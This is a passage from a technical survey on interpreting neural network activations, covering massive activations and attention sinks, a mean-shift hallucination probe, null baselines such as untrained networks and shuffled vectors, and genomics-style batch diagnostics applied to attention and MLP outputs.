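| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

The variation in massive activations is unimportant in all six models, but their constant value is essential in only some. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which ones, even within the Gemma-2 family. The claim that massive activations carry no information about the input is therefore better supported than the claim that networks cannot work without them.

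The effect of an offset also depends on the layer. Timkey and van Schijndel's rogue dimensions had almost no effect in the last layer of GPT-2, but a constant that is no longer used there may still be essential in the middle of the network.

### Massive activations without sinks, and sinks without massive activations

A network whose performance collapses when a constant is removed might have learned to work without it if the network had been designed differently. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each attention head. The model performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations.

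Sun, Canziani and colleagues took this further by training LLaMA-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. In the standard design, called pre-norm, each block normalizes its input but adds its output to the residual stream without normalizing it. Nothing then limits how large a coordinate can grow, and the next normalization turns a vector with a few huge coordinates into a nearly fixed one. The table shows the results of changing this design. The sink ratio is the share of attention heads in which the first token is a sink.

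| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of block outputs | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalization replaced by a function that squashes each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention gate computed from the current activation | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

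The second and third designs kept the sinks but had much smaller extreme values. In the last design, most sinks disappeared while the largest value grew tenfold. Sinks and extreme values are therefore separable, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute the fact that they usually occur together to pre-norm. Removing either one did not worsen perplexity.

The gate in the fourth row is an explicit substitute for the factor 1 − p. It replaced sinks only when it depended on the current activation. When the gate was the same for every input, the sink ratio stayed above 40%. This is good evidence that sinks do more than add a constant, because a constant gate could have replaced them if that were all they did.

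*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports a related test on existing models, in which the three largest coordinates were fixed at zero or at their median throughout the network. Average attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049 in Llama-3-8B, barely changed in GPT-2, and rose slightly in Pythia-410m. Yet prediction loss rose in all three models, from 3.2–3.8 to 8.3–14.1, whereas fixing three random coordinates added at most 0.18. GPT-2 and Pythia must therefore use these coordinates for something besides maintaining the sink. The test used only eight texts, and fixing a coordinate at every token and layer is a harsher change than the one Sun, Chen and colleagues made.

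The extreme size of the values may be useful mainly during training. Because of normalization, making a vector longer hardly affects what the next block computes, but it weakens the gradient (the signal that training uses to adjust the weights) passing back through the normalization step. A sink token collects gradients from all the later tokens that attend to it, and a long vector there limits the total. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes this explanation and supports it with an experiment in which weakening these gradients by another method shrank massive activations substantially but left the sinks in place.

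Which coordinates become massive depends largely on chance during training. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds and found no overlap between their three largest coordinates. Within a trained model, however, the largest coordinates were the same for ten unrelated passages. First-position activations from two such versions would therefore be very easy to tell apart, even if the constant had exactly the same function in both.

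### Hallucination as a difference between means

An offset can also carry the information a researcher is looking for. Examples include the refusal vector described earlier and the mean difference in activations between a model finetuned on a narrow topic and the original model. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) argues in detail that the same is true for hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported.

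The experiments used three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three datasets (TruthfulQA, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial). The models processed existing answers, some factual and some hallucinated, rather than generating their own, and the researchers recorded the activation at the last token. For each model and dataset, they subtracted the mean activation for factual answers from the mean for hallucinated ones to get a vector δ.

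They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen factual one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector reaches 1. Projecting each activation onto δ, the difference between the two means, gave an average AUROC of 0.834. A logistic regression probe that used all coordinates, with a penalty on large weights, reached 0.952. The projection therefore achieved about three quarters of the probe's advantage over chance, although δ explained less than 3% of the total variance.

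The remaining quarter also depends on the means. A coordinate whose mean is the same for both kinds of answer can still help a probe if it is correlated with the noise along δ, because the probe can use it to cancel the noise. Linear discriminant analysis does this using only the difference in means and an estimate of how the coordinates vary together. With a correction for the difficulty of estimating so many correlations, it reached 0.920.

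When Lee and colleagues removed the direction δ and fitted a new probe, AUROC fell to 0.499. They take this as confirmation that the mean difference is necessary. But removing δ makes the two means equal, so by the equal-means theorem we would expect AUROC to collapse even if δ reflected only a quirk of punctuation. The result is therefore weak evidence by itself.

A nonlinear classifier is a more informative comparison because it could have used differences in spread or shape. A small neural network trained on the same activations came within 0.002 of the linear probe for every model and dataset. For these texts, nearly all the detectable difference between groups does seem to be a difference in means.

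### Whether the hallucination offset is an artifact

A large mean difference could still come from how the datasets were built. For example, the false answers in a dataset might differ in style from the true ones if different people wrote them. Lee and colleagues ruled out answer length as the explanation. Length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.610, and removing its effect changed the probe's score by no more than 0.003.

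Two of their other arguments are less convincing. Probes trained on random labels scored at chance, which shows that the method does not produce a spurious signal, but the signal it finds could still concern something other than truth. The result was similar across the three models, but all three were given the same texts, so any peculiarity of those texts could affect all of them.

The researchers also compared the directions of δ. They split TruthfulQA into two halves with no question categories in common and computed δ in each. The cosine between the two vectors averaged 0.85 over the three models, compared with 0.12 between vectors from different datasets. They concluded that the datasets contain different types of hallucination, each with its own direction, and that artifacts were not the main reason for the difference.

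But a dataset-specific artifact would produce the same pattern. Both halves of TruthfulQA share a format and a way of writing false answers. If those answers have a recognizable style, it will appear in both halves, giving a high cosine, and be absent from the other datasets, giving a low one. Splitting by category shows that δ does not depend on the question's topic. Separating the two explanations would require the same type of hallucination in datasets produced in different ways, or different types in a single dataset. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that artifacts may still contribute.

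The direction also failed to carry over to text a model wrote itself. In a small test with 817 answers generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, δ from the prewritten answers gave an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than chance. Its cosine with the mean difference for the generated answers was −0.095. "Hallucination signal" is therefore too broad a name for δ, but these results do not prove that δ was an artifact, because reading someone else's false statement may well differ from making one.

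The paper's best evidence comes from an intervention that changed Qwen2.5-7B's activations at layer 18 while the model answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Strengthening the component along δ made the answers less truthful, and removing it made them more truthful. Ten random directions served as controls. The network therefore seems to use this direction when it chooses an answer, which a comparison of means could not have shown. But the test used one model, and the answer options came from the same dataset as δ. If δ represented the style of TruthfulQA's false answers, strengthening it might also favour those answers.

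## The case that geometry alone cannot decide

On a third view, neither the size nor the cleanness of a separation is a good guide to what the network computes, although researchers who subtract offsets and those who keep them both tend to draw conclusions from these properties. A network can depend completely on a feature that accounts for little of the variance, and a striking pattern can appear in data that lack its supposed cause. A geometric finding therefore means little until researchers compare it with a null, which is data or a model without the supposed cause.

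### Equal features with unequal variance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two independent features of a list of 32 zeros and ones, each on a separate output. The easy feature was the value of a single entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks got both right on every new input. The researchers studied the layer just before the output, where both features have the same remaining role because the network computes each output from that layer with one weighted sum.

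They measured a feature's variance by predicting the activations from the feature, the reverse of what a probe does. For a yes-or-no feature, the best prediction is the mean of the "yes" group or the mean of the "no" group. The measure is therefore the share of the total variance that comes from the group offsets. If a fraction p of the inputs have the feature and the two means are a distance d apart, it equals

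p(1 − p)d² / total variance.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same experiments, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The two means for the hard feature were therefore about a third as far apart as those for the easy one. The output layer can make up for this with weights about three times as large.

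A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters that matched the easy feature exactly, but no sign of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network's accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but dropped to chance on the hard one, and it remained there until they kept at least four. Yet interventions confirmed that the network used the directions for both features.

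Networks learn simple features first, which explains part of the gap. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest seems to arise because networks can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. To test whether exactly one of X and Y is true, a network can compute "X or Y, but not both" or "X without Y, or Y without X", and the intermediate results differ. Lampinen and colleagues also measured the variance explained by every combination of the hard feature's inputs. On this measure, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first. The original measure had therefore missed some variance that belonged to intermediate steps of the hard computation.

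Rare features also explained less variance than common ones, partly because the variance a feature explains depends on how often it occurs. For a given distance between means, explained variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of inputs with the feature. A feature present in 10% of inputs would therefore explain only 36% as much variance as one present in half of them (0.09 compared with 0.25).

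The direction of the bias is hard to predict in general. Image networks without skip connections favoured colour, the easiest feature to learn, while ResNets, which have skip connections, favoured shape, the slowest to learn. A researcher therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that simple features are always exaggerated.

When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature as both features became more predictive. Variance may therefore indicate which features a newly fitted probe will rely on, even where it is a poor measure of the features the original network depends on.

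Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the intermediate values look random to anyone without the key. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a scheme, but the example shows that a computation need not be visible in the geometry.

### Random concepts with the same geometry

The opposite mistake is to attribute a pattern to the wrong cause. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied unembedding vectors. A language model has one for each token in its vocabulary, and it scores a possible next token by the dot product of that token's vector with the final activation. These vectors are weights, not activations, but their geometry raises the same questions.

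Park and colleagues centered and whitened the vectors of Gemma-2B and estimated one vector for each of 593 noun categories in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Their theory predicted that a parent category's vector should be at right angles to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's. For example, the difference between "mammal" and "animal" should be at right angles to "animal", so that making a word more animal-like does not favor mammals over birds. The measured cosines between parent vectors and these differences were close to 0, as predicted.

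In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern for categories of unrelated words, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", and when they replaced the trained vectors with random ones. They attributed the pattern to whitening, which pushes the vectors towards being orthogonal to one another, and to the high dimension, in which random vectors are nearly orthogonal anyway. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.02.

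A small example shows why this is enough. Suppose six tokens, a to f, have vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other, and someone invents a category containing a, b and c.

1. Represent the category by its average, (a + b + c)/3, and a subcategory containing only a by the vector a.
2. The difference between child and parent is a − (a + b + c)/3 = (2a − b − c)/3.
3. Its dot product with the parent is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0.

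The orthogonality is exact although the category means nothing. It follows from the nesting, because every token in the child is also in the parent. (Golechha and colleagues use sums in their version of the example, for which this particular result fails, but averages match the scaling in the original theory.)

Park and colleagues also reported that sibling categories form the corners of a simplex, the general name for shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra. This is even less surprising, since any four points that do not lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron. The size of the shape is more informative. In the comments on Golechha's earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a reader pointed out that ChatGPT had chosen the "random" words, most of which named concrete objects. The reader tried tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary and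 still got simplices, but smaller ones than for animals.

### Which null to choose

A member of Park's team replied to the earlier post, agreeing that the first version of their paper lacked baselines and describing several new ones. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) later added another baseline. The first four rows of the table come from Park and colleagues, and the last comes from Nava and Wyart.

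| Test | Keeps | Destroys | Cosine near 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real vectors, random parent | Trained vectors, real categories | Nesting and the relation between child and parent | No |
| Shuffled vectors, all words | Nesting | Link between a word's vector and its meaning | Yes |
| Shuffled vectors, separate 70% samples | Partial overlap of child and parent | Meaning and exact nesting | No |
| Real vectors, separate 70% samples | Meaning | Exact nesting | Yes |
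| Vectors built from word co-occurrence | How often related words appear together | Anything else the language model learned | Yes |

The random-parent control cannot rule out that nesting explains the pattern, because almost any data would give a result far from 0. For example, if a child vector c and an unrelated vector r have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine between c − r and r is −0.71, because r appears in both with opposite signs.

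The orthogonality remains when the vectors are shuffled and every word stays in its categories, so Golechha and colleagues were right that the original result alone was not evidence about meaning. Park and colleagues then broke the nesting by estimating each category from its own random 70% of words. On average, only 70% of the words in the child's sample would then also be in the parent's. If the word vectors were orthogonal and the parent had three times as many words as the child, the expected cosine would be about −0.19. Park and colleagues found clearly negative cosines with shuffled vectors, and they mention −0.2 as far too large to be chance in so many dimensions. With the real vectors, the cosine stayed near 0. This is good evidence that the words of a category share something in Gemma, since a different sample of animal words gives nearly the same "animal" vector.

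Nava and Wyart asked the narrower question of whether the pattern requires a mechanism for representing hierarchies. They found that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often, and that this association falls roughly exponentially with distance. They constructed word vectors from this curve alone, and these had nearly the same orthogonality. The model also predicts that principal components will separate broad categories first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. Gemma's vectors followed this order much more closely than a shuffled baseline.

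The two conclusions are compatible. The geometry reflects meaning when compared with shuffled words, but it is not evidence of anything specific to hierarchies when compared with co-occurrence statistics. The model may still use it. A null comparison can rule out an ordinary cause only if the null preserves that cause. For instance, permuting group labels destroys every link between label and activation, so a batch artifact would pass a permutation test as easily as a real difference.

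### Untrained networks as a baseline

Another control is to run the same inputs through a network with the same architecture but random weights, which removes what the original network learned. This baseline can be surprisingly strong because a wide layer with random weights computes many different functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth function. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) describes a simulation in which about 100 random features were enough for a linear probe to recover two hidden coordinates almost perfectly.

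They then tested DINOv3, an image model, on computer-drawn scenes of four people and two animals. The scenes came in two visual styles, with 10,000 images per style and the same kinds of layout in both. They fitted linear probes on one style to predict the figures' positions, then tested them on that style and on the other. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and true positions.

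| Test images | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The trained network's lead over the untrained baseline is a better measure of what training added than the whole 0.91, and that lead was just as large when the style changed. For the animals, the untrained network's predictions in the other style were no better than chance, while the trained network still reached about 0.76. The researchers had centered the activations within each style, which was safe because positions varied within both styles.

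The size of the lead depends on how well the researcher fits the baseline. The probes had a fixed penalty on large weights. This put the untrained network at a disadvantage because its activations varied less, so its probes needed larger weights. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation, the lead within a style shrank from 0.41 to 0.22.

They recommend also predicting the activations from the positions, which is how Lampinen and colleagues measured variance. Positions explained 18% of the variance in the trained network and 2% in the untrained one. But on two simpler image benchmarks, they explained more of the variance in the untrained network, even though probes on it were less accurate. Its activations varied along only a few directions, so a few properties of the image could account for much of the variance. A feature can also be important while explaining little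 of the variance, as the hard feature in Lampinen's networks would explain only about 5%.

A trained network may use a feature even if a probe can read that feature equally well from an untrained network. In Lampinen's experiments, a linear probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, and the trained network still used it. An offset can also exceed the untrained baseline without being informative. An MLP's output bias usually starts at zero and grows during training, so a separation due to this constant would be absent from an untrained copy.

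Similar baselines have cast doubt on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that autoencoders fitted to untrained transformers often scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as those fitted to trained ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, and interpretability fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. On artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

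### One direction with several meanings

Sometimes a pattern found in one dataset needs to be checked against a second. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to interpret single coordinates of BERT's last layer by reading the ten sentences with the highest values for each coordinate. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for coordinate 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events, and in novels, they described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

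The researchers had two people look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were top-ranked or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that ranked highest on a single coordinate, 82% of those that ranked highest on a random direction, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Across four text collections, each coordinate appeared to have 2.5 different meanings on average.

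UMAP plots and a linear classifier both separated the four collections well. Each collection occupies its own region of activation space, so the sentences with the highest values along a direction come from a different part of the space in each collection. Sentences close together in BERT's space also tend to be similar in meaning, so a collection's top ten sentences often have something in common whatever the direction encodes. Centering each collection would not help, because subtracting the same vector from every sentence in a collection doesn't change their ranking along any direction.

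The random directions preserved the cloud of sentences and removed only the link with BERT's own coordinates. Their success suggests that individual coordinates are not special, but it does not imply that BERT has no meaningful directions. To look for some, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five bands by their value on a coordinate and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from band to band. This happened for 23–30% of word–coordinate pairs within a single collection. For about 1.6% of pairs, the trend ran the same way in all four collections. That is a small share, but if the collections were unrelated, we would expect only about 0.06% based on the single-collection rates.

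## Does a separation consist only of differences in mean and norm?

Two groups of activations can differ in their means, their norms, their spread around the mean, or subtler aspects of shape. Any of these differences can make the groups look separate in a plot. Centering each group removes a separation due only to a difference in means, but not the other kinds.

Ning and colleagues reported a separation between attention and MLP outputs that is a good test case. They describe their plotting choices in detail, and several of those choices limit what the plots can show.

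### How Ning and colleagues made the plots

They recorded activations at six points in every layer: after each of the two normalization steps, at the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, and in the residual stream after each addition. The separation is between the two block outputs, before the network adds them to the residual stream. The texts came from PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919. GPT-2 processed 128 passages of 1,024 tokens and LLaMA-7B processed 64 passages of 2,048, so each model produced 131,072 activations at every point.

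The researchers kept 7 middle layers of GPT-2 and 22 of LLaMA. Each layer has two blocks, which gives 14 groups of outputs for GPT-2 and 44 for LLaMA. They left out the first position because the extreme norm of its activations would have hidden everything else. It is unclear which size of GPT-2 they used. They name GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, but they number the layers from 0 to 11, which fits the smallest GPT-2.

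They plotted the outputs in three ways: PCA on the raw vectors, PCA after scaling every vector to length 1, and UMAP with cosine distance. Attention and MLP outputs occupied different regions in all three plots.

They ran PCA without centering, to keep the origin in place. If all the outputs share a large mean, the first axis points roughly along it, and a group with longer vectors lies further out on that axis. A difference in length alone can then look like a separation. But a PCA plot is a projection, so if two sets of points don't overlap in the plot, they don't overlap in the full space either.

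Averaging matters more. The researchers fitted PCA to all the activations, but each plotted point is one block's output at one position, averaged over all passages. Averaging over n passages divides the standard deviation of independent variation by √n, which is about 11 for GPT-2 (128 passages) and 8 for LLaMA (64 passages). Suppose two groups have means half a standard deviation apart along some direction. The best cut along that direction classifies only 60% of individual activations correctly, and a plot would show two clouds that almost coincide. After averaging over 128 passages, the means are 5.7 standard deviations apart and the cut classifies 99.8% of the averages correctly. With 64 passages, the means are 4 standard deviations apart and the cut classifies 97.7% correctly.

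The content of the passages mostly cancels in these averages. Each cloud in the PCA plots is therefore a set of estimated means, one per position, so the plots can show little except differences between means.

Scaling to length 1 removes differences in length between individual activations, but it doesn't remove a direction shared by a whole group. If the scaling comes before the averaging, as the description suggests, it also introduces a difference in length between the group averages. The average of many unit vectors has a length of about the square root of the average cosine between pairs of them. Two groups with average cosines of 0.49 and 0.09 would have averages of length 0.7 and 0.3, although every vector had length 1.

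The UMAP plots are better evidence that individual outputs separate, because they involve no averaging. The researchers fitted UMAP to 100,000 randomly chosen outputs and then added 500,000 others to the plot. Cosine distance ignores length but not offsets. In the earlier example, a shared vector three times as long as the individual parts gave unrelated activations a cosine similarity of 0.9. If attention and MLP outputs each had such a shared vector, at right angles to each other, the offsets alone would produce two tight clusters in UMAP.

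The separation appeared in every repetition of UMAP, so it did not depend on a particular random start. Some LLaMA runs also contained stray points far from the rest. In one run, the researchers traced some of these to a full stop in a recipe and others to vertical bars in a different passage. The two groups overlapped in the plot, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.08, so activations that overlap in a UMAP plot are not necessarily similar.

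### Separation by layer

Ning and colleagues also plotted activations layer by layer. The average length of the activation vectors rose with depth in both models and jumped in the last layer. Later layers would have dominated the plot, so the researchers scaled each vector to length 1. The scaled activations shifted steadily across the plot from one layer to the next.

A running sum like the residual stream produces such a progression even if the layers' contributions are unrelated. Neighbouring layers lie close together, distant ones lie further apart, and length grows with depth. Suppose every layer adds a vector of the same length, at right angles to all the earlier ones. After i layers, the sum is √i times as long as a single layer's vector. For i < j, the cosine between the sums after i and j layers is √(i/j), which is 0.98 for layers 20 and 21 and 0.5 for layers 5 and 20.

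A smooth path through the layers is therefore weak evidence that a model refines its representation step by step. These plots also show averages over passages or positions, so the path mainly follows the sum of the blocks' average outputs.

### Offsets without bias parameters

Attention and MLP blocks in GPT-2 both end by adding a learned bias vector, and these biases alone could separate the two kinds of output. The value vectors in the attention heads also have biases, which add a constant to the output because attention weights sum to 1. Anyone with the model's weights can calculate these constants, subtract them and redraw the plot.

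LLaMA's linear layers have no bias parameters and its RMSNorm adds no shift, so bias parameters cannot explain its separation. Its blocks can still have nonzero average outputs. The MLP multiplies two functions of its input, and if these tend to rise and fall together, their product is positive on average even when each averages zero. Attention sinks can also add a nearly constant term to the attention output. A researcher can find such offsets only by averaging outputs over many texts, and the result depends somewhat on which texts are used.

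### What the genomics diagnostics measure

Biologists have several standard measures of how strongly batches separate. The earlier 1,000-dimension example is a useful test of these measures because we know that its two groups separate strongly. Their means are 8 apart, and a linear classifier distinguishes them almost perfectly.

A reported percentage of variance explained by group means little unless the reader knows the denominator. When the denominator is the total variance, the group offsets account for only 1.6% in the example. *Comparison of statistical methods and the use of quality control samples* instead measures how well the batch label predicts each of the first five principal components. In a very large sample, the first component in the example has a variance of 17, and the gap accounts for 16 of it, or 94%. *Data normalization for addressing the challenges in the analysis*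 describes a version that divides the variance of all components significantly related to batch by the variance of the top 50 components, which gives 17/66, or 26%, in the example.

Guided PCA uses the group labels to find the direction along which the groups differ most. *Detecting and Quantifying Variability in Mass Spectrometry-Based Metabolomics Datasets* credits it to Reese and colleagues (2013) and explains the procedure.

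1. Make a table Y with one row per activation and one column per group, containing 1 where the activation belongs to the group and 0 elsewhere.
2. Multiply the transpose of Y by the data matrix X. The result has one row per group, which is the sum of that group's activations.
3. Run PCA on these rows and keep the first direction.
4. Divide the variance of the original data along this direction by the variance along the first ordinary principal component. The ratio is called δ.
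5. Shuffle the labels many times and count how often δ comes out as large as the real value.

In the example, δ is 1 because the gap also lies along the first component of ordinary PCA. If the content had a variance of 170 in some other direction, δ would fall to 0.1, although the groups would be just as easy to tell apart. *The importance of batch sensitization in missing value imputation* describes δ as the proportion of total variance due to batch effects, but in the example that proportion is 1.6%. Guided PCA also uses only the group sums, so it cannot detect groups that have equal means and differ in spread.

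The silhouette compares distances. For one activation, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

which is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. In the example, a is about 44.7 and b about 45.4, so s is about 0.016. To reach 0.5, the group means would have to be about 77 apart instead of 8. The value also depends on preprocessing. *A benchmark of batch-effect correction methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* calculates silhouettes from the top 20 principal components. In a very large sample this would raise the example's value to about 0.38, because PCA would keep the gap and discard 980 directions of noise.

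Biologists often use 1 − |s| to score how well a correction has mixed the batches. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, found 66 publications in Nature Portfolio journals that used such scores, and argued that the scores are unreliable. Because b refers only to the nearest other group, a batch that overlaps with one other batch gets a good score however far it lies from the rest. In their simulation with four samples, the score was 0.98 both with no batch effect and with a strong one. On real data from bone marrow and breast tissue, it ranked poorly corrected data above well-corrected data.

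The same problem would arise for a network if each block in each layer had its own label. If the attention outputs of two layers overlapped, both would have silhouettes near 0, however far they were from every MLP output. Rautenstrauch and Ohler propose a modified score, BRAS, which takes b over all the other groups and uses cosine distance. This fixes the nearest-group problem but not the high-dimension problem. With the overall mean subtracted, the 1,000-dimension example gets a BRAS of about 0.97, which looks like almost perfect mixing.

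kBET and LISI examine each activation's nearest neighbours. *BEENE* describes the usual form of kBET, which takes a random 10% of the points and uses a chi-squared test to compare the labels among each point's neighbours with the labels in the whole dataset. The score is the share of points for which the test finds a significant difference. LISI, according to *Online single-cell data integration through projecting heterogeneous datasets*, is 1/Σp², where p is the share of neighbours with each label. With two groups of equal size, it runs from 1 for complete separation to 2 for complete mixing.

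kBET and LISI both detect the gap in the example. With 500 activations per group, about 85% of an activation's 50 nearest neighbours come from its own group, kBET rejects mixing almost everywhere, and LISI is about 1.3. The 0.7 difference between a and b strongly affects which activations are nearest, because the distances from one activation to the others have a standard deviation of only about 0.9. But about 15% of neighbours still come from the other group, so the clean islands in Ning and colleagues' UMAP plots suggest that attention and MLP outputs differ by more than the groups in the example do.

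| Diagnostic | Value in the example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by group | 1.6% | Small gaps spread over many coordinates |
| Guided PCA | δ = 1 | Differences in spread, and gaps that are small beside other variation |
| Silhouette | 0.016 | Gaps that are small beside typical distances |
| kBET | Rejects almost everywhere | Whether means or spreads differ, and by how much |
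| LISI | 1.3 | Whether means or spreads differ, and by how much |

These diagnostics can also disagree on real network activations. Treis, Moshkov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Encoder, Different Winner*, calculated several of them for models that process microscope images of cells. For one model and dataset, they compared ordinary crops with crops that had everything outside the cell blacked out. On scales where 1 means perfect mixing of batches, blacking out the background lowered LISI from 0.49 to 0.09 and kBET from 0.72 to 0.05, but raised BRAS from 0.64 to 0.74. The measures probably disagree because BRAS averages over all distances, while the other two depend on the closest points.

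In genomics, good measurements of the same cell type should mix, so poor mixing suggests a fault. Attention and MLP outputs need not mix, because the two blocks compute different functions. *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* runs kBET separately for each cell type, so that differences in the proportions of cell types don't count as batch effects. In a network, limiting the comparison to one kind of token would probably still not make the two blocks' outputs mix.

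### What to shuffle in a permutation test

A permutation test can use any of these measures, recalculating the measure after shuffling the group labels. With 131,072 tokens, shuffling the labels of individual activations would make even a trivial difference statistically significant. It would also treat tokens from the same passage as independent, which they are not.

A claim about attention and MLP blocks in general rests on far fewer cases. GPT-2 has seven blocks of each kind, so a better test swaps the labels "attention" and "MLP" within whole layers, which can be done in 2⁷ = 128 ways. Swapping the labels in every layer gives the same separation, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/128, or 1.6%. LLaMA's 22 layers allow about four million arrangements.

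The accuracy of a linear classifier in the full space is a poor measure for this test, because in 768 dimensions a flat boundary can divide 14 points in general position in any way. If each block's outputs lay close to their mean, a classifier could separate odd layers from even ones just as well as attention from MLP. In two dimensions, however, a straight line would separate 14 points labeled by coin flips only about 1% of the time. The layout in the PCA plots is therefore some evidence that the type of block matters, though it does not explain why.

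### Differences in spread

Groups with equal means and equal average length can still be easy to tell apart. Suppose two groups have mean zero in 1,000 dimensions. In group A, the first 500 coordinates have a variance of 1.1 and the rest have a variance of 0.9. In group B, these variances are swapped. The average squared length is 1,000 in both groups, and a linear probe does no better than chance. But a classifier can add up the squares of the first 500 coordinates and subtract the squares of the rest. The result averages 100 in group A and −100 in group B, with a standard deviation of about 45 if the coordinates are independent and normally distributed. Under that assumption, assigning positive results to group A and negative results to group B is correct 98.7% of the time.

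Attention and MLP outputs do differ in this way. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million activations of each type, subtracted the mean, and measured how evenly the remaining variation was spread over directions. Their measure, the effective rank, starts from the singular values σₖ, which are proportional to the standard deviations along the principal components:

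pₖ = σₖ / Σσⱼ, effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ).

If r directions have equal singular values and the rest have singular values of zero, the effective rank is r. Multiplying every activation by the same number doesn't change the effective rank, so a difference in effective rank is not a difference in mean or overall scale.

Wang and colleagues measured an effective rank of 515 for attention outputs and 703 for MLP outputs in a middle layer of the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions. The other models they tested were similar, with effective ranks of roughly 60% of the available dimensions for attention outputs and around 90% for MLP outputs. They traced much of the gap to the matrix at the end of the attention block, which compresses the heads' combined output.

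Attention and MLP blocks may also change the spread of the residual stream in opposite directions. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that, at a bottleneck layer in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on average attention raised the effective rank of the residual stream by 5.4% and the MLP lowered it by 6.6%. The directions of these changes were the same for both models on all three datasets. Attention can raise the effective rank even though its outputs have low rank, because a low-rank addition evens out the spread if it falls in directions where the residual stream otherwise varies little.

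### A ladder of tests

A better test would remove one kind of difference at a time and check whether a classifier can still tell the groups apart. Attention and MLP outputs suit this test well because each layer produces one of each for every token. The two groups therefore cover the same texts, tokens and positions, so subject matter cannot explain their separation.

The classifier can use the pairing too. It receives both outputs for one token and has to pick the attention output, so random guessing is right half the time. All passages from one book should stay together, either in the training data or in the held-out data. Otherwise the classifier could benefit from having been trained on neighbouring text.

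1. Raw: train a linear classifier on individual outputs, without averaging.
2. Norm-matched: scale every output to length 1 and train the classifier again.
3. Group-centered: subtract each group's mean, estimated from the training books.
4. Covariance-matched: whiten each group with its own covariance, also estimated from the training books.
5. Nonlinear classifier: train a small neural network on the centered data and another on the whitened data, and test both on the held-out books.

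Scaling has to come before centering because scaling can move the means apart again. In the earlier example, nine tenths of a group lie at −1 and one tenth at +9, so the mean is 0. Scaling every point to length 1 moves the mean to −0.8.

Each block in each layer also needs its own mean. If a researcher subtracted one mean from all attention outputs and another from all MLP outputs, the offsets between layers would remain. A neural network could then learn to recognize each of the 14 clusters separately.

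| Data and classifier | If the classifier falls to chance | If it still succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, linear | The plots owe their clarity to averaging or to a nonlinear difference | Individual outputs differ in some way |
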